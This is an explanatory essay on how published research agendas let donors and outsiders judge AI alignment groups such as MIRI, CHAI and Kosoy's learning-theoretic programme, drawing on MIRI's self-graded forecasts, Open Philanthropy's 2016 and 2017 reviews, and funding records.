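# Public research agendas as a way to hold AI alignment organizations to account

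## What is a public research agenda, and what do the best-known ones commit their authors to?

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that do what the people responsible for them intend. Much of the work is theoretical, and donors may wait years to learn whether it was useful. Some researchers publish a public research agenda, a document that lists the problems they intend to work on and explains why they chose them. Outsiders can then hold the researchers to account by comparing what they did with what they announced and acting on the difference, for example by moving their money.

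The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that spent most of its history looking for a mathematical theory of safe AI and has lately turned to outreach and policy. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It opened in August 2016, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician, told the interviewer Will Petillo that she moved from a career in software to alignment, working on it at first in her free time and later with MIRI's support.

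An agenda is more specific than a mission statement. Russell's *Progress Report* (2023) gives CHAI's objective as turning AI research "towards provably beneficial systems", which many very different kinds of work could serve. A grant proposal is narrower than an agenda and includes a budget. Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* asked donors to pay for a third researcher in her small group for about a year. It set out what the money would buy and three ways the project could fail, the first being that she might find nobody suitable. It raised no money. A list of open problems is meant for other people to work on. The UK's AI Security Institute, acting as a funder, publishes such a list under the heading "Research Agenda", and UK AISI's *Learning Theory* is one page of it. The list does not commit the institute's own researchers to work on any problem that nobody else takes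 up.

How much an agenda commits its authors to depends on whether they name problems, explain why they chose them, state success criteria (what would count as a solution, in advance), give dates, and say what would make them stop. MIRI has published two agendas, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) and *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (AAMLS; Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). Kosoy's fullest account of the learning-theoretic agenda is *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). CHAI's nearest equivalent is a series of progress reports.

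| Agenda | Problems | Reasons for the choice | Success criteria | Dates | Stopping condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations, Soares and Fallenstein | Six topics | Four explicit tests | In outline | None | None |
| AAMLS, Taylor and colleagues | Eight problems | Explicit | Mostly grounds for rejecting an answer | "At least the next year", in a separate announcement | None |
| CHAI, Russell | Five broad areas | General | A general standard of proof | None | None |
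| Learning-theoretic, Kosoy | Five problems, 18 numbered directions | Explicit but very broad | Precise for many single directions | A hope for 2028 | None |

### MIRI's two agendas

Soares and Fallenstein divide the 2014 agenda into three areas. The largest, highly reliable agent design, covers how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, how it should choose between actions, how it should reason without time to work out everything its knowledge implies, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Error tolerance is about machines that do not resist correction. One toy problem is to find preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button, but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. Value specification is about machines that learn what people want. For example, a machine trained on pictures of happy people labeled "good"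 might learn to build smiling dolls.

The authors wanted problems that were tractable, that few others were studying, that bore on alignment in particular, and that nobody could safely leave to future AI systems. They call program verification "absolutely crucial" but left it out because a large community was already working on it. Their choices are harder to defend on the third test, relevance to alignment in particular. They admit that some readers think decision theory and logical uncertainty sound like general AI theory. They reply that such theory would help with intelligent systems of every kind but would make aligned ones "markedly easier" to design, and the case for much of the agenda depends on that judgment.

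Logical uncertainty is an example of the kind of problem an agenda entry describes. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box containing an elaborate machine that drops a ball through one of two exits. Ordinary probability theory can represent doubt about which machine is in the box, but not the doubt of a reasoner who has the full blueprint and still doesn't know which exit the ball will take. This is because the theory assumes that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences. Practical reasoners are nearly always in the second position, as when a programmer has read every line of a program but doesn't know what it will print.

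The paper restates the puzzle in formal logic. Some sentence of arithmetic is true exactly when the ball leaves by the top exit, so a sound method of giving probabilities to sentences would cover the box too. The first difficulty is consistency. A reasoner with unlimited time could spread its probability over every consistent way of marking all sentences true or false. A limited reasoner has to use markings that look consistent so far and discard each one when it finds a contradiction. For example, if the reasoner knows nothing about two sentences, A and B, there are four markings, each with probability 1/4, so A has probability 1/2. If it then proves that A implies B, it discards the marking with A true and B false, and the other three rise to 1/3 each. A now has probability 1/3 and B has 2/3, even though the reasoner has observed nothing new about the world.

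The second difficulty is the prior, meaning the probabilities the reasoner holds before it has proved anything. A satisfactory prior would have to give nonzero probability to the complete theories that extend ordinary arithmetic, and a computer would have to be able to approximate it. Soares and Fallenstein report that Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive prior, and that Will Sawin and Abram Demski had then proved that no program can approximate it. They add that it was not yet clear which properties such a prior should have, or which it could have. So in 2014 an outsider had grounds to reject a proposal but no full description of what would solve the problem. When MIRI later developed logical induction, it had to supply its own criterion.

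The agenda's closest thing to an overall success criterion is an analogy with chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mere mechanism could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. Nobody could build such a machine, but after that, programmers knew what their shortcuts were meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of intelligent agents in general, but set no date for producing one. They accept that work begun this early may turn out to be irrelevant, but do not say what would show that it had.

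MIRI (2016) announced that three researchers, half its team, would spend most of their time on the 2016 agenda "over at least the next year", and MIRI's *New paper* repeated the figure of about half when the agenda came out. A donor can check a staffing commitment like this without knowing any mathematics, but neither the 2014 agenda nor Kosoy's includes one.

"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" covers eight problems in designing learning systems that stay in line with their operators' interests as they become more intelligent and autonomous. MIRI meant it for a future in which advanced AI arrives fairly soon and develops from present-day machine learning. The first problem, inductive ambiguity identification, is how a system could notice that its training examples do not settle a new case. Taylor and colleagues retell an old parable about an army classifier that seemed to tell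 Soviet tanks from American ones but had learned only brightness, because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sun and all the American ones under cloud. A better system would notice that it had never seen a Soviet tank under cloud, and would ask for clarification. In the problem of conservative concepts, a system with the same kind of doubt should make the cautious assumption instead. MIRI's example is a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and is unsure whether the cat is food, and should simply assume that it is not. Mild optimization is the problem of designing systems that stop once they have achieved a goal well enough.

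Taylor and colleagues explain more clearly which solutions would fail than which would succeed. They count a solution as unsatisfactory if it works only because the system has not discovered some fact or thought of some strategy. They also want guarantees that, after a certain period, the system makes no significant mistakes at all. They therefore reject conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives each case a set of possible labels and can ensure that the set contains the right one about 95% of the time. An outsider could apply the same test to MIRI's later proposals.

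### CHAI's programme

CHAI (2020) describes the center's purpose as "to understand and solve the problem of control" in AI. Its central idea is a machine that is uncertain what people want and learns it from them. Researchers model this as an assistance game, in which a person and a robot both try to maximize the person's payoff, but only the person knows what it is. CHAI researchers used the idea in "The Off-Switch Game" to explain why a robot might let people switch it off. Timelines dates the first version of that paper to November 2016.

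For example, a robot might believe that its plan is worth 10 to its owner with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Going ahead is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, and the owner stops the plan only when it is bad, the average is 8. Waiting is best only because the robot is uncertain. If it were sure that the plan was worth 10, it would gain nothing by waiting. The result also depends on the owner judging plans correctly. CHAI (2022) lists later work on people who are unsure of their own preferences and people who give noisy, partial rewards.

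CHAI's commitments are looser than MIRI's. Numbered references in its 2022 report let a reader trace lines of research back to the 2020 report, but the numbered items are things CHAI had already produced. Russell groups the next year's publications under assistance games, recommender systems, adversarial robustness, cooperation among several agents, and social impacts. None of the five comes with a test or a date, and almost any paper about AI could fit under the last. The report does set a general standard, that it must be possible to prove a system will work in both expected and unexpected situations. Otherwise it measures the year by output: 32 papers by student researchers, four doctorates, and a simple way to beat Go programs of superhuman strength. That last result is striking, but a donor had no earlier promise to compare it with. CHAI seems to have regarded an agenda as still to be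 written, since it convened 51 people in October 2022 with the aim of producing one for verifiable AI systems.

Even the assistance game rules out few alignment approaches. *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018) presents the approaches it surveys as special cases of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (the technical name for the assistance game).

### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

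Kosoy first published her agenda in 2018. She wanted theorems about what a learning agent can guarantee, and treated any particular algorithm as a way to prove that some guarantee is achievable. The guarantees are mostly regret bounds.

Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with an agent that already knew its environment. Suppose one slot machine pays $1 with probability 0.6 and another pays $1 with probability 0.5. Over 1,000 plays, someone who knew the odds would stay at the better machine and expect to win $600. A newcomer who spends 100 of those plays on the worse machine would expect 900 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.5 = $590, so the regret is $10. A regret bound is a theorem that caps this loss for every environment in some class. If the cap is the square root of the number of rounds, the learner loses at most 100 over 10,000 rounds and at most 1,000 over a million. The cap per round falls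 from 0.01 to 0.001 and keeps falling with more rounds, which is one precise definition of learning.

No such theorem holds where mistakes are permanent. For example, a learner might have to choose between two unmarked doors that lock behind it, one leading to a reward of 1 in every round and the other to no reward ever. Whatever rule it uses to choose, it will lose on average at least half the available reward in one of the two possible arrangements. Kosoy calls these situations traps and lists them among the open problems. Her five main problems are all gaps in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which no computer could run.

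Another gap is that the real world is too complicated to be among the hypotheses a learner can hold. Kosoy therefore lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world and assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose the learner has to discover only that option A pays between 0.4 and 0.7 on average and option B between 0.5 and 0.6. An agent that already knew this would pick B, which guarantees an average of at least 0.5, so the theory measures regret against 0.5 a round.

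In 2023 Kosoy announced a forthcoming paper on this setting and listed numbered follow-up directions. Kosoy published the paper in 2024 as *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. Direction 3.2 was to find an analogue of an existing measure of how hard a class of environments is to learn. Kosoy later added the note "We did even better", which appears to refer to Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). Direction 3.3 was to determine how much computation such learning needs. Kosoy and Pathak's *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) does this for one special case, in which rewards and constraints are linear. It gives a learner that runs in polynomial time, with regret that grows as the square root of the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors. It also shows that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so an efficient method for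 them is very unlikely to exist.

Anyone with the training can check this, as a simpler learner in the same paper shows. It plays one option for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes, which shrinks the noise to about 1/√n. If the average falls outside the region the learner treats as possible, it enlarges the region. Kosoy and Pathak prove that the number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of n, so the blocks that end in an enlargement waste about n rounds in total, ignoring logarithms. In every other block the learner loses at most about 1/√n a round, or T/√n over a run of T rounds. The total regret is therefore about n + T/√n, and setting n = T^(2/3) balances the two terms. For a million rounds, that means blocks of 10,000 and a regret on the order of 20,000, compared with 1,000 for the better learner, ignoring constants in both cases. A skeptic can check each step and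 either find a mistake or accept the result, whatever they think of Kosoy or AI risk.

The same skeptic cannot learn from the proof whether the result matters for alignment. Kosoy and Pathak argue that alignment is fundamentally a learning problem, and they cite earlier suggestions, including Kosoy's agenda, for the claim that this kind of learning is crucial to it. The theorem therefore counts as progress on the same agenda that supplies the reason for thinking it important. Kosoy also argues more broadly that any fundamental question about intelligent agents is relevant. She reasons that an AI lacking some aspect of agency will probably be too weak to protect humanity, while an AI that has that aspect without our understanding it will probably be misaligned. If she is right, almost any theorem about agents would fit the agenda.

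She acknowledges that a proof of safety would still leave open whether its assumptions hold, much as a provably secure cryptographic protocol still fails a user whose password is their birthday. She told Petillo that the theory might apply to real systems in three ways: it could be combined with a future theory of deep learning, it could lead to entirely new algorithms, or it could work by analogy, with provable toy models guiding the design of systems nobody can prove things about. Each is a forecast about how AI will develop, and people have to judge it like any other forecast.

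Kosoy's agenda is uneven on the other questions. It has the most explicit final success criterion of the four, which is that an AI is aligned when it maximizes the user's utility function as judged by the user's own beliefs. It also has a public record of outcomes, because Kosoy later annotated the 2023 text. Besides the success at 3.2, she reports that one concept she had proposed already existed in the literature under another name, that outside researchers had made significant progress on another direction without her knowing, and that a conjecture was false as stated. Her annotations are undated, so it is hard to work out her rate of progress from them. Her plan has four steps, from solving the foundational problems to building a working system, but no timetable. The closest thing to a deadline is the closing line "See you all in 2028", which she qualifies with "I hope..." in a footnote.

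Kosoy also remarks that the work had so far met no obstacle that cast doubt on the entire endeavor, but she does not describe what such an obstacle would look like. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is unusual in having written down a stopping condition. It expected to stay with its theoretical problems until it grew enough to branch out or became "more pessimistic about tractability". Outsiders can see whether ARC has grown, but a donor would learn that its staff had become more pessimistic only when they chose to mention it.

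## How have donors and outsiders used an agenda to judge progress?

MIRI once gave donors a simpler way to follow its work than reading the mathematics. It forecast how much progress it would make in a year on each part of the 2014 agenda, then graded itself at the end of it. MIRI's review of 2016 lists the forecasts beside the grades.

| Area | 2015 forecast | 2015 result | 2016 forecast | 2016 result |
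|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | Modest | Sizable | Sizable | Sizable |
| Decision theory | Modest | Modest | Modest | Modest |
| Vingean reflection | Modest | Modest | Limited | Modest-to-strong |
| Error tolerance | Modest | Limited | Modest | Limited |
| Value specification | Limited | Limited | Modest | Weak-to-modest |

Progress met five of MIRI's ten forecasts, exceeded two and fell short of three. All three shortfalls were in error tolerance and value specification, where MIRI had planned to put more of its effort in 2016. MIRI explained that this work was still very preliminary, and that writing up results and proposals had taken time away from research. It had now overestimated its progress on error tolerance two years running, which could be useful information for a donor who cared mostly about machines that accept correction.

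The grades are weak evidence in other ways. MIRI marked its own work and never defined words such as "modest". Two of the results used "strong" and "weak", which appear in none of the forecasts. Repeating the 2015 results as forecasts for 2016 would have been exactly right in three of the five areas, while MIRI's own forecasts were right in two. The grades also came late, as MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) did not appear until the end of July 2016.

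### Open Philanthropy's 2016 review

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, wanted outside opinions on MIRI's research. MIRI sent it five results from the previous 18 months, four on logical uncertainty and one on programs that reason about programs like themselves. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favor work by newer staff, to show what an extra hire might contribute. Four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read the four written papers, with two advisors reading each one. Open Philanthropy also recruited eight external reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student. The remaining result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a program officer, reviewed it, after MIRI presented it in person. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to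 understand why the agenda might matter for safety.

The advisors had to judge how much progress the results made on MIRI's agenda, regardless of whether the agenda was any good, and how much the risk from AI would fall if more of this work were done. An agenda helps outsiders mainly with the first question, because a group can deliver everything it announced and still have chosen the wrong work.

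Open Philanthropy reported that reviewers of both kinds found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its external reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Summarizing its advisors' view, Open Philanthropy compared the whole output to one to three years' work by an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student. The advisors thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more.

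The advisors generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion on relevance "particularly tentative". Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the four.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers, but it gave $500,000. Several of its reasons for giving anything had little to do with progress on the agenda. They included MIRI's early work in describing the alignment problem, the researchers it had inspired, and the time its staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy also said what it would probably want to see in two years: a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the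 research, impressive results from the newer machine learning agenda, or some new kind of impact. This gave MIRI something like success criteria, which its own agenda had mostly lacked.

Other donors kept supporting MIRI. Excluding the Open Philanthropy grant, its income rose about 13% in 2016, to roughly $1.79 million. The fundraiser that began shortly after the review came out raised $596,000, short of its $750,000 target, but donations were strong in December. Dewey and his colleague Nick Beckstead had themselves recommended MIRI to individual donors.

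### Could the reviewers have recognized progress?

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, to predict them. Soares published his predictions and his replies to the reviewers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016).

| Paper | Chance of "good" from external reviewers | What reviewers said |
|---|---|---|
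| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | Neither external reviewer was excited by the result, though one liked the general area |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | 8% | One external reviewer found problems in the proofs; the other thought it added very little |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 25% | Very mixed |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 10% | Technically impressive, high risk and high reward |

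If the verdicts were independent, the chance that at least one paper would do well was 1 − (0.80 × 0.92 × 0.75 × 0.90), or about 50%, by these numbers. One did, so Soares's general pessimism was about right, although he had given that paper only a 10% chance. He had also written that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the online learning result incorrect. An external reviewer then wrote that the proofs as written were not enough to establish the result, but suspected that they could be fixed. Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. A reviewer can raise this kind of objection without knowing anything about MIRI's motives.

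MIRI also predicted more generally to Open Philanthropy that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, explained why in a note that Soares excerpts. He thought progress at this stage mostly meant getting clearer about the problems. For example, people might begin by joking that it could be dangerous to hold an AI's off switch, and later realize that nobody knows how to make a machine indifferent to being switched off. Yudkowsky expected the techniques that eventually worked to have very simple cores, which reviewers would think they could have come up with themselves. He took difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused. If he was right, difficult mathematics was a poor measure of MIRI's progress.

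Bayes' rule shows how much this would matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reviewer is unimpressed with probability 0.8 if MIRI has made real progress and 0.95 if it has not. After one unimpressed review, a donor who starts out 50% confident of progress should be 0.40/(0.40 + 0.475), or about 46%, confident. Eight such reviews would lower that to about 20% if they were independent. The reviewers would all lack the same background, so their reviews would not be fully independent, and the donor's confidence should end up somewhere between 20% and 46%. A single favorable review should change the donor's confidence much more, from 50% to 80%, because it has probability 0.2 with progress and 0.05 without.

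On these numbers, MIRI was right that an unfavorable review shows little about its progress. But if qualified outsiders can hardly tell whether MIRI is making progress, donors must either trust MIRI's own view of its work or wait for another kind of evidence.

Dewey did not think misunderstanding explained most of the reaction. In a personal assessment in 2017, he wrote that the reviewers had generally described the papers' questions and purposes accurately, and that he had discussed the work at length with the advisors. AI researchers had also taken up other topics MIRI had proposed, such as machines that accept correction, so dislike of MIRI's style could not fully explain the reaction. He estimated around a 20% chance that a mature version of its work on highly reliable agents would significantly help if little other alignment research took place, and around 10% given the alternatives.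 He had found no case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system, and said that attempts to use axioms this way were most likely to raise his estimate. He still favored funding some of the work, partly because few others would pay for it.

Soares took some of the blame. Dewey had asked which specific failures an advanced AI would suffer if its programmers did not understand logical uncertainty, and Soares had tried to answer. He later said he should have explained at the start that MIRI mostly did not choose its problems that way.

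There was also a dispute about whether the test was fair. Soares had offered Open Philanthropy another paper, "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", and put its chance of a "good" from external reviewers at 40% or more. The paper is about whether players who are all learning about one another can each hold a set of hypotheses that includes how the others really behave. A leading AI conference accepted it, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet the other selection criteria. Including it would have raised the chance of at least one good verdict from about 50% to about 70%, again assuming independence. Soares had also thought of "Inductive Coherence" and the online learning paper as a single result, interesting because their methods conflict, but the reviewers judged them separately.

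One donor to MIRI objected to the comparison with a graduate student. He argued that making a vague problem precise can be most of the work, and that a supervised student usually fills in details of an existing field. A reviewer replied that the reviews had considered this. For instance, an external reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" had asked why its definitions were the right ones for a reasoner with limited resources, and saw no obvious way to fix them. The donor accepted that he had misjudged what the reviewers were assessing, but he still gave MIRI money. A disagreement remained about how much benefit of the doubt to give MIRI when it could not explain clearly why a theory was useful. He tended to suspect that the theory was good but badly explained, and thought Open Philanthropy was more inclined to suspect that the theory itself was weaker.

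### Logical induction and the 2017 renewal

The confidential fifth result, which changed the funding, was logical induction, developed by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI. It addresses the agenda's problem of logical uncertainty. In this framework, a market has a share for every mathematical statement. Each share pays $1 if its statement turns out to be true, and its price is the reasoner's probability for that statement. The reasoner meets the criterion if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

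Suppose the market keeps pricing "this digit of π is a 5" at 20 cents for one distant digit after another. About one digit in ten is a 5, so a trader can sell a share each time and keep 10 cents on average. If a statement and its negation together cost $1.10, a trader can sell both, pay out $1 whichever is true, and keep 10 cents. A market that satisfies the criterion has to correct both kinds of mistake in the long run. "Inductive Coherence" had dealt with logical relationships and the online learning paper with patterns. The simple methods for the two had clashed, but Garrabrant showed that one algorithm could do both.

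MIRI considered this possibly its most significant technical result. It also helped with self-trust, which is why progress on Vingean reflection beat the forecast in 2016. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees concern the long run. An Open Philanthropy advisor had already objected to "Inductive Coherence" on similar grounds, saying he wanted to know whether a fixed system was behaving reasonably.

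In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, close to the amount it had decided against in 2016. It attributed the decision largely to a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. It had also made more grants in the field by then, and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. Its advisors' opinions, on balance, still left it skeptical that the research was valuable, but the case for a "nontrivial chance" that it would prove extremely valuable had become more robust.

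On the illustrative numbers above, one enthusiast could outweigh several unimpressed readers, but a funder who consults enough experts may find an enthusiast by chance. If it consults ten, and each has a 5% chance of being impressed when there has been no progress, the chance that at least one is impressed is about 40%. Open Philanthropy had looked before and found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited, but it did not say how many people it had asked.

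Outsiders could not check the judgment either, because the decisive 2017 review stayed private. When an academic asked about it, Open Philanthropy replied that it did not have permission to share the reviewer's name or reasoning. Open Philanthropy had published the earlier *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), so anyone could compare that criticism with the papers.

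CHAI secured its initial funding more easily than MIRI, although it had no record to review. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the center, or about $1.1 million a year, more than twice what MIRI received. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016* (2016) justifies the grant on the grounds that an academic center would help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to enter. Stuart Russell's standing as a computer scientist partly substituted for a track record. In 2021 the center received a further $11,955,246 over five years, which Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) describes as support for more research and student training. MIRI's detailed agenda gave critics more to examine, but it did not bring MIRI more money than CHAI received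 as a well-placed newcomer.

### How funders judge such work now

In 2025 the head of a policy advocacy group that had run out of money accused five major AI safety funders, including Open Philanthropy, of judging most governance grants by intuition. He had previously worked on public grants for homelessness services, where every application was scored against a written rubric. One program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged. His rejection letters from AI safety funders contained no scores, and some gave hardly any reasons.

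He had an obvious interest in the matter, but the replies largely confirmed his description. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said he did not believe any functional fund had formalized criteria, and the critic replied with examples from ordinary philanthropy. Another grantmaker said cost-effectiveness was so hard to estimate correctly that funders mostly had to make qualitative judgments. A third feared that applicants would chase whatever the rubric measured. The Long-Term Future Fund did average its managers' scores, on a scale from −5 to +5, and approved grants above a threshold, but it did not assign points for particular qualities. Open Philanthropy had published a list of considerations, such as track record and strategic judgment, and said it weighed them "holistically". *Our grantmaking process*, from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, likewise asks for a theory of change and a track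 record, but allows exceptions for projects whose route to impact is vague.

A rubric could be useful for recording whether a research group did what it announced in its agenda. It would be less useful for judging relevance, because the score would still depend on somebody's opinion. Relevance was the question Open Philanthropy's advisors were least sure about in 2016. Some funders now choose the problems themselves. For example, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) lists research areas, with project ideas and eligibility criteria for each.

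Other funders rely on panels of individual judges. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve part-time recommenders in its main 2026 round, and they recommended about $63 million across 115 grants. Lightcone Commons, a new fund with a similar process, expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Its fifteen evaluators include Soares and Yudkowsky, whose own work was being evaluated in 2016.

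Few grants are likely to get the scrutiny that MIRI got. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post from Coefficient Giving, describes tens of billions of dollars waiting on a tiny number of people able to vet projects. Manifund expects Coefficient Giving to donate about $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, with the equivalent of 75 full-time staff. Dewey spent 100 hours on a $500,000 grant. At that rate, $1 billion would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 people working full-time for a year, not counting outside reviewers. Larger grants need fewer hours per dollar, so this is only a rough indication of the shortage.

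Donors can save some of this effort by paying for finished work. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on machines that accept correction, had paid $75,000 in retroactive prizes by the end of September 2026. Its judges can read the result before they decide, but researchers need another source of income until then.

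## What does it cost to publish an agenda, and what does it cost not to?

Publishing an agenda could harm the research it describes in four ways. It may cause lock-in, where researchers stay with a direction because they announced it, even after the reasons for it have weakened. It may also lead to performative planning, where researchers keep a plan for how it looks to outsiders when it no longer guides their work. Writing for outsiders takes time away from research. Finally, researchers who expect outsiders to judge them may drift toward problems that outsiders can follow, even when other problems matter more. Lock-in and performative planning are easy to confuse, but outsiders can tell them apart by checking whether the group still works on its published plan.

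### What happened to the AAMLS agenda

MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda is a useful test because its lead, Jessica Taylor, publicly explained why she stopped working on it. She had the idea for it around March 2016, when she thought safety researchers should spend more time on machine learning and some of her colleagues had begun to expect advanced AI sooner. MIRI then announced that half its research team would spend most of their time on the agenda for at least a year.

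Taylor described that year differently in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (2017). Around September 2016 she worked on logical induction. In November and December she tried to understand why Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about alignment, then turned to a philosophical problem about induction, and later to strategy and how groups form beliefs. She was officially the lead throughout but "mostly did other things". She thought this was mostly the right choice, though it made the official story "somewhat misleading".

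Toward the end of this period, MIRI published its review of 2016, in which it reported having made "more headway" on the agenda. MIRI also acknowledged relatively little progress in the two areas the agenda concentrated on and said it remained to be seen how tractable the problems were, so a careful reader had some warning. A donor who looked only at activity would have been reassured, because MIRI had held three workshops on the agenda and hired an assistant, Ryan Carey, to work on it with Taylor. Outsiders can check a staffing commitment only if the staff tell them how they spent their time. Taylor spoke only for herself, so her essay does not show what her colleagues did that year.

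Taylor blamed the slow progress mainly on how hard the problems were and how she had chosen them. Researchers on the agent foundations agenda had strong intuitions that solutions existed before they found any. Before logical induction, for example, it was already plausible that some method would handle logical uncertainty given unlimited time. The argument for an AAMLS problem was usually weaker: an existing approach had a flaw, people seemed to manage somehow, and so a better approach probably existed. For example, one problem is how to give a system a goal about the outside world rather than about its own reward signal. People have such goals, but a mathematician can't tell from that what to prove, and Taylor was not sure the problem had a recognizable mathematical statement. Her most concrete work, on inductive ambiguity identification, now looked to her like a dead end.

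This suggests that the agenda's lack of success criteria hurt the researchers as well as the donors. Taylor preferred theory to experiment, and it is hard to direct theoretical work without knowing what would count as a solution.

Taylor moved on from the agenda within about a year, even though Open Philanthropy had named impressive results on it as one thing that might change its mind about MIRI. That is evidence against lock-in. It looks more like performative planning, since the agenda stayed official and kept the same official lead after she had mostly stopped working on it. But this is only one case, and a biased one, because researchers who feel bound to a stale plan are unlikely to write an essay about leaving it.

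Taylor also came to doubt agendas in general. Every alignment agenda she knew of either contained problems that looked impossible or left out large parts of the subject, and she expected any solution to come from perspectives nobody had yet. She still thought agendas were good for introducing people to the field and breaking the problem into parts, and that solving one of the listed problems might change how researchers saw the rest. If she is right, a group that delivers exactly what it announced may have learned little, and a donor would be wrong to reward it for consistency.

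There is also some evidence of pressure to appeal to outsiders. Taylor had counted the agenda's accessibility as a significant but secondary point in its favor. She later argued that trying to satisfy outsiders makes research worse, because they are worse at telling good research from bad. Researchers may then start to confuse what impresses outsiders with what is good. She still thought it was weakly positive on balance for outsiders to be able to understand the work, and planned to do the research first and explain it afterwards.

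Soares was more concerned about time. He considered the effort spent drafting write-ups one of MIRI's main errors of 2016, and MIRI planned to write fewer papers in 2017. But the results it wrote up in 2016 included logical induction, which won over the reviewer behind Open Philanthropy's $3.75 million grant. MIRI had raised about $2.3 million from all sources in 2016, so writing up that result was well worth it, at least financially.

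### MIRI's private research programme

In 2017 MIRI started a new line of research that involved building software to test its ideas. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments used to train modern AI systems, because MIRI thought the resulting systems were too opaque to align. MIRI published the general themes but not the technical details. In *2018 Update* (2018), Soares announced that most of MIRI's research would now be nondisclosed-by-default, meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them.

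Some of Soares's reasons were about the time and attention that publishing takes. He compared MIRI's ideas to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes, hundreds of pages of observations about electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later turned into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. Soares thought that explaining MIRI's ideas while they were still at the notes stage would take a lot of time and help few people. He also thought researchers concentrated better when they were not imagining how their work would look to others.

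His other reasons concerned danger. A better understanding of how to align AI might also help people build more powerful AI, and Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which ideas would do so. Interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, was a harmless advance because it keeps track of errors without making computers faster. But probability theory, which can't be used by itself to recognize a cat in a picture, was central to the discovery of methods that can.

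According to Soares, MIRI's researchers had begun to flinch from ideas whose risks they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed not to share anything. Keeping research private by default let them have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish. The evidence for this benefit is self-reported, and thinking more freely may not have led to more progress.

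Soares expected the policy to have serious drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, outside researchers would miss useful ideas, MIRI would get less feedback, and secrecy would create social and practical burdens. Donors would also find it harder "to know whether our work is worth supporting". He planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment but expected MIRI to bear most of the other drawbacks in full. One reason he now found the policy workable was that money had become less of a bottleneck, partly because donors had already been so generous.

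Donors still had a few indirect signs. Soares wrote that people who were not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new work either, which suggests that donors could judge the unpublished research by the public work. But MIRI later described its public work as "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". Donors could also track hiring, though this showed how fast MIRI was growing and not whether its research worked. MIRI had set out to hire ten researchers in 2018 and 2019. MIRI (2018) reported two hires so far that November, and MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported three.

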